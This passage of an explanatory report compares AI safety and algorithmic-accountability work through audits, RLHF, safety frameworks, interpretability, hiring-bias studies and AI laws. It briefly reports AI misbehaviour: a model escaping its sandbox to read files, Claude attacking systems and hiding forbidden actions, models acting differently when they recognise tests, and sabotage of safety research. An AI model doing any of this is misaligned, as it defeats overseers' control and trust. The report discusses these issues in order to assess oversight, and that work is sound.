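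| Timing | After the products were on sale | Before release |
| Access | The same as any customer's | The model with its reasoning visible for 10 working days, plus internal information |
| Publication | By the researchers | By Anthropic, in a long quotation |

METR received Mythos 5.1's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic employee. It then ran three tests of its own. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers.

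Anthropic published two remarks from METR that were unflattering to the company. METR thought it plausible that training had specifically prepared the model for tasks like one of the three tests. It also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated the gain from an earlier model, which they put at about fourfold. So an evaluator can publicly disagree with the company that invited it, and an early test can find a danger before anyone encounters it.

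METR based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, and used one other source that it couldn't disclose. It also said it had not set out to verify whether the model stayed below the thresholds in Anthropic's policies. "Tested by METR" does not mean that METR approved the release.

This kind of testing is still not routine everywhere. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that companies tend to publish tests of capabilities and risks but involve few outsiders in them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but part of the fall may be due to the new questions and companies added that year rather than greater secrecy.

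### Why asking the model questions is not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sets out what an auditor can learn from different kinds of access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues presented the paper at FAccT, although several of them worked at safety organisations such as Apollo Research. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, as *Gender Shades* did. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and retrain the whole model, and outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and the company's own test results.

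One problem with black-box audits is that they can test only a tiny share of possible inputs. Suppose a model fails dangerously on one request in a million. An auditor who sends 10,000 typical requests has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If customers send 100 million requests a day, the failure happens about 100 times a day. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to a request push the model towards the failure, which is much faster than guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use.

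Black-box results can also mislead. Suppose an auditor tests a hiring model with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and the vendor knows about the test. The vendor can pass by hiding names from the model, even if the model still marks down graduates of historically black colleges. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers without fixing the flaw.

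*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because such access gives evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model, lets an auditor repeat a query as often as needed, and carries less risk than handing over the model. This is mostly compatible with Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have more than the minimum. But the paper goes too far in treating black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in use. That is a fair assumption for a face classifier, but a frontier model may recognise a test and behave differently.

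METR could read Mythos 5.1's reasoning and some internal results, which is more access than developers usually gave in early 2024, according to Casper and colleagues. But METR doesn't report inspecting or retraining the model.

Companies fear that deeper access would let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms, legal duties like those of auditors in other industries, and an interface through which auditors can run any analysis without copying the model. *Expanding External Access* suggests sharing full transcripts of internal tests so that evaluators can check the reported results, though the transcripts might contain hazardous information.

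According to Raji and Buolamwini, researchers who study a product without the company's invitation may break its terms of service or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they use the product in ways the company doesn't advertise. *Gender Shades* avoided this risk by using the products as an ordinary software developer would. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack has to ask it for something the company prohibits, and may lose their account.

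In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for such work, in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. This would protect the freedom to publish, but researchers would still see no more than customers do. An invited auditor may see much more but usually has to agree to keep some of it secret, so for now outsiders generally have to choose between deep access and independence.

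### The charge of audit-washing

An audit can make a company look responsible without changing what it does. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* likens this to greenwashing. For example, American regulators required Google to undergo privacy assessments, and one suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against several of Google's services. The Fund distinguishes such an assessment, which measures a firm against its own goals, from an audit against external standards.

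Meta's civil rights audit shows that an honest auditor can't make a company act on the findings. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company (then called Facebook) hired Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace to lead the audit. In an 89-page report in 2020, they criticised Facebook's handling of voter suppression and hate speech and called some of its decisions serious setbacks. Facebook replied that it would adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them. Nobody could force it to adopt them, and the next year a whistleblower's documents revived the same criticisms.

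The German Marshall Fund proposes more demanding audits, with rules that specify who conducts them, what they cover, why they are done and which standards apply. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 is clear on the first two, since the evaluator was independent enough to disagree and examined a narrow question about automating research. It is weaker on standards, because no common standard fixed the tests or what counts as passing. As for purpose, Anthropic uses outside findings to inform its launch decisions, but it both wrote the thresholds and judged whether the model had crossed them. In the German Marshall Fund's terms, that decision rests on an assessment rather than an audit.

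Meta's auditors and METR still published information their hosts might have preferred to leave out, and the Facebook report gave critics something specific to quote. But neither the auditors nor the public could impose consequences, the last part of Bovens's definition of accountability.

### From incident databases to risk reports

Aviation investigators record accidents so that other airlines can avoid them. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI opened to the public in 2020, does this for AI. Anyone can submit an event, and most entries rely on news stories. Relying on news works when a victim complains and a journalist reports it, so the database covers wrongful arrests much better than near misses.

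Frontier developers now publish their own incidents, and California law requires them to report the most serious ones. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. A public database would probably never have recorded this. But Anthropic, which published the incident, also rated it as low in severity and chose how to describe it. More rarely, outsiders examine an incident, as METR did with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

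In Raji and colleagues' audit, auditors use a social impact assessment to describe how a system might change people's health, rights, culture or communities, and to judge how severe the harm would be in the setting where it is used. The setting matters because a smile detector in a photo booth could do very different harm from one in a job interview, even if the software is similar.

The nearest frontier equivalent is the risk report. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, starts from the threat that the model might use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. It then examines how this could happen. The report doesn't begin with a particular group of people because this harm could reach almost anyone.

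Anthropic redacted parts of the text but gave its technical employees access to the redacted passages and planned to show them to some outside reviewers. It also asked reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a better check than full secrecy, though people without access still can't judge the missing evidence.

Incidents can change these assessments. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Medical device makers must similarly update their hazard analyses when they discover new risks. Anthropic isn't known to have made a similar revision because of a biased decision in a customer's product, and its card has no overall risk rating for discrimination.

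### Error rates without a decision

Calculating the error rates in the COMPAS dispute required a decision, an outcome to compare it with, and a record of each person's group. In Broward County, these were the risk label, later criminal charges and the defendant's race. A frontier model does not make a single kind of decision. It may rank job applicants for one customer and write recipes for another, and its developer may know nothing about the applicants.

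When an employer uses a frontier model for hiring, auditors can examine the employer's decisions, and New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. But the employer can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and the developer can't see whom the employer rejects. This is an instance of the old problem of many hands, because the evidence for an audit is divided between the two companies.

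A developer could still set up a standard test, such as giving the model 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in graduation year and counting how often it prefers the older applicant. This would show a difference in treatment but not an error rate, because nobody knows which invented applicant would have done the job better. The result might also depend on the wording of the prompt. If the model chose the older applicant 49% of the time with one prompt and 41% with another, the developer could honestly publish either figure.

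*Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, proposes a "Fairness Card" for this problem. Testers would disclose the family of prompts they used, how much results vary between random runs, how often the model refuses, and which version they tested. The card would make fairness claims easier to compare, but someone would still have to choose a use worth testing.

The older measures fit one part of a frontier model's behavior well, its refusals, because declining a request is a yes-or-no decision and testers have already labelled each request in their sets as harmful or benign. In Anthropic's app, Fable 5.1 wrongly refused 0.45% of benign questions about self-harm. That figure combines all the languages Anthropic tested, so it doesn't show whether wrongful refusals are more common in some languages than in others. To find out, Anthropic would mainly need larger test sets and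 a separate result for each language.

### The applicant who wants an answer

Mitchell and colleagues expected people affected by a model to read its card and use it to seek remedies. However, *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than they serve those people.

System cards are even less useful to them. Anthropic's card directs readers to a support page, but a rejected job applicant is not Anthropic's customer and may not know which model the employer used. Even if she found the right card and read all 210 pages, she would learn how well the model writes exploits and whether it can hide its intentions from a monitor, but not why it ranked her below another candidate or whom to ask for a second decision.

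In the European Union, people harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation, and sometimes to a remedy. Casper and colleagues note that explanations based only on a model's inputs and outputs are often unreliable. The deeper access they want for auditors could also help a job applicant assessed by an automated system, if it extended to someone acting for her. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 and could question a member of Anthropic's staff, while the applicant can write to the employer, which may not be able to explain the decision.

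## Which AI safety tools entered frontier oversight, and do they help with fairness?

Frontier developers now rely on three tools that safety researchers invented or promoted: training from human feedback, capability evaluations tied to a safety framework, and interpretability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its makers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. Safety researchers wanted these tools mainly to keep models under control, but in experiments, feedback training and interpretability have also changed how models treat job applicants and borrowers, sometimes in unexpected directions.

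### Training from human feedback

A language model that has only learned from text will continue whatever a user types, helpfully or not. Developers turn it into an assistant in three steps:

1. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
3. Developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. They add a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

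In the usual version, only the gap between two scores matters. If answers A and B have scores a and b, then:

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

With no gap, the choice is a coin toss. With a gap of 1, raters pick A about 73% of the time.

The method spares designers from writing down everything that makes an answer good, since raters only have to recognise a better one. But it handles disagreement badly. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B. The reward model learns to score A about 0.4 higher than B, and that score doesn't record who the 40 were or why they disagreed. Training magnifies the majority's preference. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that initially gave each answer half the time will give A about 98% of the time. If the 40 share a religion or a dialect, the finished model will rarely give the answer that group prefers.

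Rebecca Johnson (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Measuring the Machine* about how developers report results. In 2022, OpenAI released InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, and compared it with an older model using a single "win rate" that merged many different human judgments into one number.

Training reflects the company's judgments as well as the raters', because the company hires the raters, writes their instructions and chooses the requests. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticises its own answers against written principles, so the people who write those principles take over part of the raters' role. Neither human rating nor Constitutional AI requires a developer to consult the people a model may later assess, such as tenants or job applicants.

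### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

In a frontier safety framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns help with chemical or biological weapons. If tests suggest that a model crosses it, as they did for Mythos 5.1, the company has to add safeguards such as classifiers. Classifiers are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

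Capability tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If testers can't get a workable plan out of a model, the model may be unable to produce one, or the testers may have prompted it poorly.

Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, included a promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 the company stopped making that promise unconditionally and began publishing a roadmap of goals, which it may revise as long as it records the changes.

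Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports the outcome of one of these goals. In February, the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, meaning ways around its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it was moderately confident of meeting it. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological classifiers between April and September. Anthropic again judged its own result, declaring the goal complete on 6 October, nearly three months early.

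The October roadmap also addressed the pace of development for the first time. Anthropic now thinks that rules on releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with rules on how fast development proceeds, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November the company delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Derek Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. The company's shares rose on the news. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the safety community, once the company's closest ally.

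The delay is evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a model even when no fixed rule forces it to. But outsiders could at least have checked the company's conduct against the 2023 promise, which is much harder to do with a roadmap that the company can rewrite.

### Looking inside the model

Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction. The simplest way to find that direction is to run the model on many texts that involve the concept and many that don't, then subtract the average activations for the second set from the average for the first. Researchers can then test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour by pushing the activations along it, which they call steering, and checking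 whether the answers change.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds many directions at once, without anyone having to name the concepts first. It learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Ideally each entry, or feature, has a single meaning, but researchers can easily mislabel one, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests. That paper also warns that computing budgets and design choices affect which features the network learns. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that differences in design and testing make it hard to judge how well the method works.

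Developers have therefore become less ambitious and more practical. Google DeepMind's team described its move away from fully reverse-engineering models in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* and gave two main reasons. First, newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading the written reasoning catches less. Second, Claude has attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Anthropic now runs monitors that inspect activations, though Lindsey doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

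One of the newer tools, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), translates a model's activations into English. One model writes a paragraph about an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the paragraph must have captured some of its information. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, AI agents with this tool were better than agents without it at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Dubach cautions in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the paragraphs can contain false claims, so auditors have to confirm them in other ways.

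### Seventy decisions by Claude 2

Anthropic tested Claude 2.0, one of its early models, for discrimination. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write yes-or-no questions about people seeking, for example, a loan, a visa, a job or parole. They discarded the unsuitable questions and kept 70. They then made a version of each question for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, 9,450 in all, and recorded how likely Claude was to answer yes.

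The model favoured women over men, non-binary people over men, and people of every other race over white people. It was less favourable to people over 60. The race and gender gaps were smaller when the model had to infer both from a name alone.

Tamkin and colleagues measured these gaps with a score based on the same curve the reward model uses. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%. When they told the model that discrimination was illegal, or asked it to ignore demographic details, the average score fell to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to only 54%. The model's decisions otherwise changed little. Even so, they said doing well on their test would not justify using a model for such decisions.

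Tamkin and colleagues could only guess at the cause, but both of their guesses involve training. The human raters' preferences may have differed from those of the typical American voter, or the model may have overgeneralized from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. If either guess is right, training from feedback replaced one bias with another. Whether a developer should correct a bias that favours historically disadvantaged groups is a political question, which they left open.

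### Taking race and gender out of a hiring decision

The instructions that worked on Claude 2 proved fragile. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several newer models to pick applicants for interview, using real IT CVs. They changed only the signs of an applicant's race or gender, and every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

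With a bare prompt, the four open models in the study had gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, Mistral's model selected black applicants for interviews at a rate 11 points higher than white applicants with the same CV. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, commercial models that their makers have since replaced, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was causing the gaps, but the gaps remained after they deleted it.

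Reading the models' reasoning didn't help detect bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. This omission is the weakness that worries Lindsey, and it occurred in an ordinary office task.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations. They used Tamkin and colleagues' invented questions to find a direction for race and another for gender, by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. As the model read a CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups along each direction, at every layer and every word. For example, if texts about white people average 3 along the race direction and texts about black people average −1, the midpoint is 1. An applicant's activation at 2.6 is moved to 1, as is every other applicant's, and the rest of the activation is unchanged.

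After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on CVs that had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically black or mostly white university. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

This is the clearest case of a safety tool helping with a problem that the accountability community raised. The researchers also had ties to the safety community. Marks is at Anthropic, and Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy. But the edit needs access to activations, so they could test it only on open models, and an employer who rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to do it. They compared only black with white and male with female. They didn't look at age, though Claude 2 had put some people at a disadvantage because of their age. Most of their prompts also lacked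 a detailed job description.

A small gap in selection rates can still matter when few people are selected. American regulators have a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer interviews 50% of one group and 47.6% of another, the ratio is 95%, which passes. If it interviews 10% and 7.6%, the gap is still 2.4 percentage points, but the ratio is 76%, which fails.

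The method also tests only counterfactual fairness, meaning that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. An employer could pass that test and still reject most applicants from a poor district because their CVs lack the internships that richer applicants could afford to take.

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) later extended the approach in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, improving counterfactual fairness on several prediction tasks with real tabular data. *GGSS* (2026) found that, in models that read images, the edit strength that reduced bias most also made the models much worse at reporting a person's apparent race or gender when asked. This loss matters for tasks that legitimately need the information, such as checking whether a set of test photographs is balanced. A milder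 edit kept more of that ability and much of the bias reduction.

### Which way does the bias run?

Karvonen and Marks found models that favoured women and black applicants, but other researchers have found the reverse. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, asked six small open models to rate how well a job suited a candidate. Their paper, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), varied the job advertisement as well as the candidate. Women's scores fell when the advertisement used words like "competitive" and "decisive", and the drop partly reversed with words like "supportive". Scores for candidates who weren't white fell when the advertisement replaced a commitment to equal opportunity with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation, the effect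 was 0.31 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for candidates who weren't white.

The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's models were much smaller, their profiles stated race and gender outright, and suggesting jobs to a candidate is a different task from choosing whom to interview. Their main gender test also changed the job titles along with the wording. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews the earlier research and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and the advertisement is worded. In one study it cites, seven of ten models scored men lower in at least one industry.

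An employer therefore can't assume that a model is biased in a particular direction, or that a finding about one model applies to another. Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest a routine similar to a frontier developer's. Before publishing an advertisement, an employer would check its wording, run the model on matched candidates from different groups, and flag any result that fails the four-fifths rule. This routine includes a fairness test with a threshold, but someone would still have to decide what must happen when a result fails it.

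### Fair decisions with race still inside

Interpretability can also uncover bias that a model's outputs don't show. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, tested Google's open model Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same finances but different names. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with black-associated names, so an ordinary audit would have found nothing wrong.

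The average difference between the two sets' activations grew from layer to layer, then almost disappeared at the last. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with white-associated names and shifted the model's activations for them towards the average for black-associated names. At the strongest setting in the middle layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Shifting black applicants' activations towards the white average had little effect. In another model, Qwen 2.5, the asymmetry was reversed.

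The strongest push was forty times the natural difference between the groups, or about 40% of the size of a typical activation. An intervention that large shows that race could affect the model's decisions, but not that it did so for any real applicant. The researchers also tried differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect, but those differences were smaller, so the same multiplier gave a weaker push.

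A lender might fairly reply that discrimination law is about decisions. A human loan officer also notices an applicant's name, and people only ask her to ignore it. The more practical worry is that someone could easily retrain the model to use the name in its decisions. With less than a dollar's worth of computing, Tripathy and Buckmann retrained a tiny part of the model so that it turned down applicants with black-associated names. An audit of the original model would not show how the retrained one behaves.

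Their study also exposed a weakness in interpretability. Sparse autoencoders found no feature for race, although steering showed that the model held information about it. That information may be spread over many features, or the dictionary may have been too small. An auditor who searched only for a feature labelled "race" could wrongly report that the model held no such information.

### When a test measures something else

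A safety test may measure only how a model behaves when it recognises a test. Dubach reports that Anthropic's translation tool indicated Claude had registered "this is an evaluation" on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but in under 1% of real conversations. This may not matter for programming, since a model has little reason to write worse code for real users, but it matters much more in a test of whether a model will deceive its users.

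Researchers can partly correct for models recognising that they are being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praises Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs that the model had recognised a test, reran the tests, and found that it behaved somewhat worse. How well this correction works depends on how well the researchers can find those signs.

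Accountability researchers have a similar problem with the matched CV, a method they took from economics. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent matched CVs to American employers, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more calls. The employers had jobs to fill and believed the applicants were real. A short prompt to a language model keeps the names but leaves out the workplace context. When Karvonen and Marks added some of that context, a gap of about 2 points grew to 11.

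*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that researchers need several kinds of question to measure a model's underlying bias, including some it rarely receives. But asking a model more questions won't show how recruiters use its answers. In an experiment that Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite, 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI whose recommendations favored some races over others, and they followed them up to 90% of the time.

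## Which agenda did governments adopt?

Governments adopted parts of both agendas, but the rules that grew out of AI safety have held up better. By December 2026, the European Union and California had imposed binding duties on developers of frontier models. The EU had, however, postponed its main rules on automated decisions until the end of 2027, and Colorado had repealed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination before it took effect.

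Statutes are a stricter test of influence than papers or summits, because a legislature has to decide who owes a duty, which harms it covers and what happens to anyone who breaches it.

| | EU AI Act: high-risk uses | EU AI Act: systemic-risk models | California: SB 53 | Colorado: SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Makers and users of AI for decisions such as hiring and credit | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Frontier developers, above all those with revenue over $500 million | Makers and users of software that influences decisions such as hiring and credit |
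| Harm covered | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Large-scale harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Refusals and worse terms for individuals |
| Main duties | Manage risks, check data, allow human oversight | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Notify people, explain refusals, offer human review |
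| Remedy | Fines; a right to an explanation | Fines | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | State lawsuits; a right to request review |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### Two parts of the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was close to the accountability community's concerns. It sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, banning a few uses and placing strict duties on high-risk ones, such as recruitment. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). That chapter is closer to the safety community's concerns.

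The hiring agent could fall under both. Its vendor would have to manage the risk of discrimination, check the training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The employer would have to tell applicants about the agent. If training the underlying model took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act would presume that the model poses "systemic risk", and the model's developer would have to run adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents.

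The two parts now run on different timetables. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The rules for hiring and similar uses were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them by 16 months. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now start in August 2028. The Council gave the amendment its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

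The delay is officially due in part to a lack of technical standards. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. But general-purpose models have no such standards either, and the Commission hasn't asked for any. It went ahead with the rules for those models anyway and pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice. The difference may be that a code is easier to negotiate with a few large developers than with every company that sells or uses hiring software. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) also criticises the delay, but she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time.

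Discrimination also became less prominent in the code of practice. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version, in July 2025, names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The rules on high-risk uses cover discrimination, which is one defence of the change, but they don't apply yet.

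Neither part provides compensation for people whom a system wrongly rejects. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Washington changes course

The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) was close to the accountability community's agenda but was not legally binding. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. As Tech Policy Press points out, even the principle on safety dealt with discrimination and called for independent audits.

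President Biden's executive order of October 2023 combined the two agendas. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. It also directed agencies to address algorithmic discrimination in housing, benefits and criminal justice. Soon afterwards, the government set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST, its standards agency, to test frontier models.

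President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended both the reporting duty and the instructions on discrimination, so it didn't favour either community.

In January 2025, the federal employment regulator removed its guidance on AI and hiring discrimination from its website. In March, *WIRED* reported that the AI Safety Institute had dropped mentions of AI safety and fairness from its agreement with outside researchers and instead asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In April, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended the harm. Studies of error rates, such as ProPublica's, are most useful in disparate impact cases.

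In June the institute dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it kept testing models for dangerous abilities related to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the administration told NIST to remove references to diversity and misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. It also called for research on interpretability and control. The federal government therefore kept the safety community's tests and research topics but dropped most work on bias.

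### From safety to security in Britain

Britain's Labour government also dropped bias from the remit of the country's AI Safety Institute. The previous government had launched the institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on frontier risks. It promised that the institute would explore everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

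In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its priorities became the use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also continued to work on loss of control, and later tested whether Claude would sabotage safety research.

British equality and data protection regulators can still act against a biased hiring tool. But unlike the institute, they don't routinely get to test a frontier model before its release, so the accountability community lost a chance to find bias early when the change was made.

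The summits also moved away from the word "safety". In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies still promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. The next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The summit's declaration called for inclusive and sustainable AI, which was closer to the accountability community's concerns, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. India called the 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

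### California's frontier law

SB 53 is milder than the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. They don't need the state's approval to release a model. Most leading developers already published frameworks, and a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

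AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with the laws that followed in New York and Illinois, which also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Mondaq.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's first law, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that businesses criticised its broad duty to manage risk and its impact assessments. Legislators failed to agree on changes at a special session in 2025, so they moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis then brought together industry and consumer advocates to negotiate a new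 framework, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

The federal government added to the pressure. In December 2025 an executive order singled out Colorado's law for criticism and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 9 April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued Colorado, and about two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended unequal effects but allowed them to discriminate to advance diversity. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

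The replacement gives rights to individuals but doesn't require companies to look for discrimination. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an employer that rejects an applicant with the help of such software has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can ask for the software's name and maker and the kinds of data it used. She can also correct factual errors and request a review of the decision by a trained person with the authority to change it.

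These rights would give her much of what a system card can't. But she can't demand a correction to a score or prediction, and the employer owes her a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If an employer rejects 95,000 people a year and 1% of them ask for a half-hour review, the reviews take 475 hours, so it has a reason to argue that they aren't commercially reasonable. Individual explanations also don't reveal patterns, so a 58-year-old applicant can learn about her own case without learning how often the software rejects people over fifty, which nobody has to count.

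The new law deals better with the problem of many hands. In suits brought under existing discrimination law, it lets courts divide fault between the employer and the software's maker, and it generally stops either from using a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. But a general-purpose chatbot falls outside the law if its maker doesn't market it for the decisions the law covers and forbids that use in its terms.

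Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and he must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

The attorney general's office has also indicated that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this isn't binding, and asks for at least a year to comply. EPIC and two other advocacy groups want stronger rules.

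### Old laws and runaway agents

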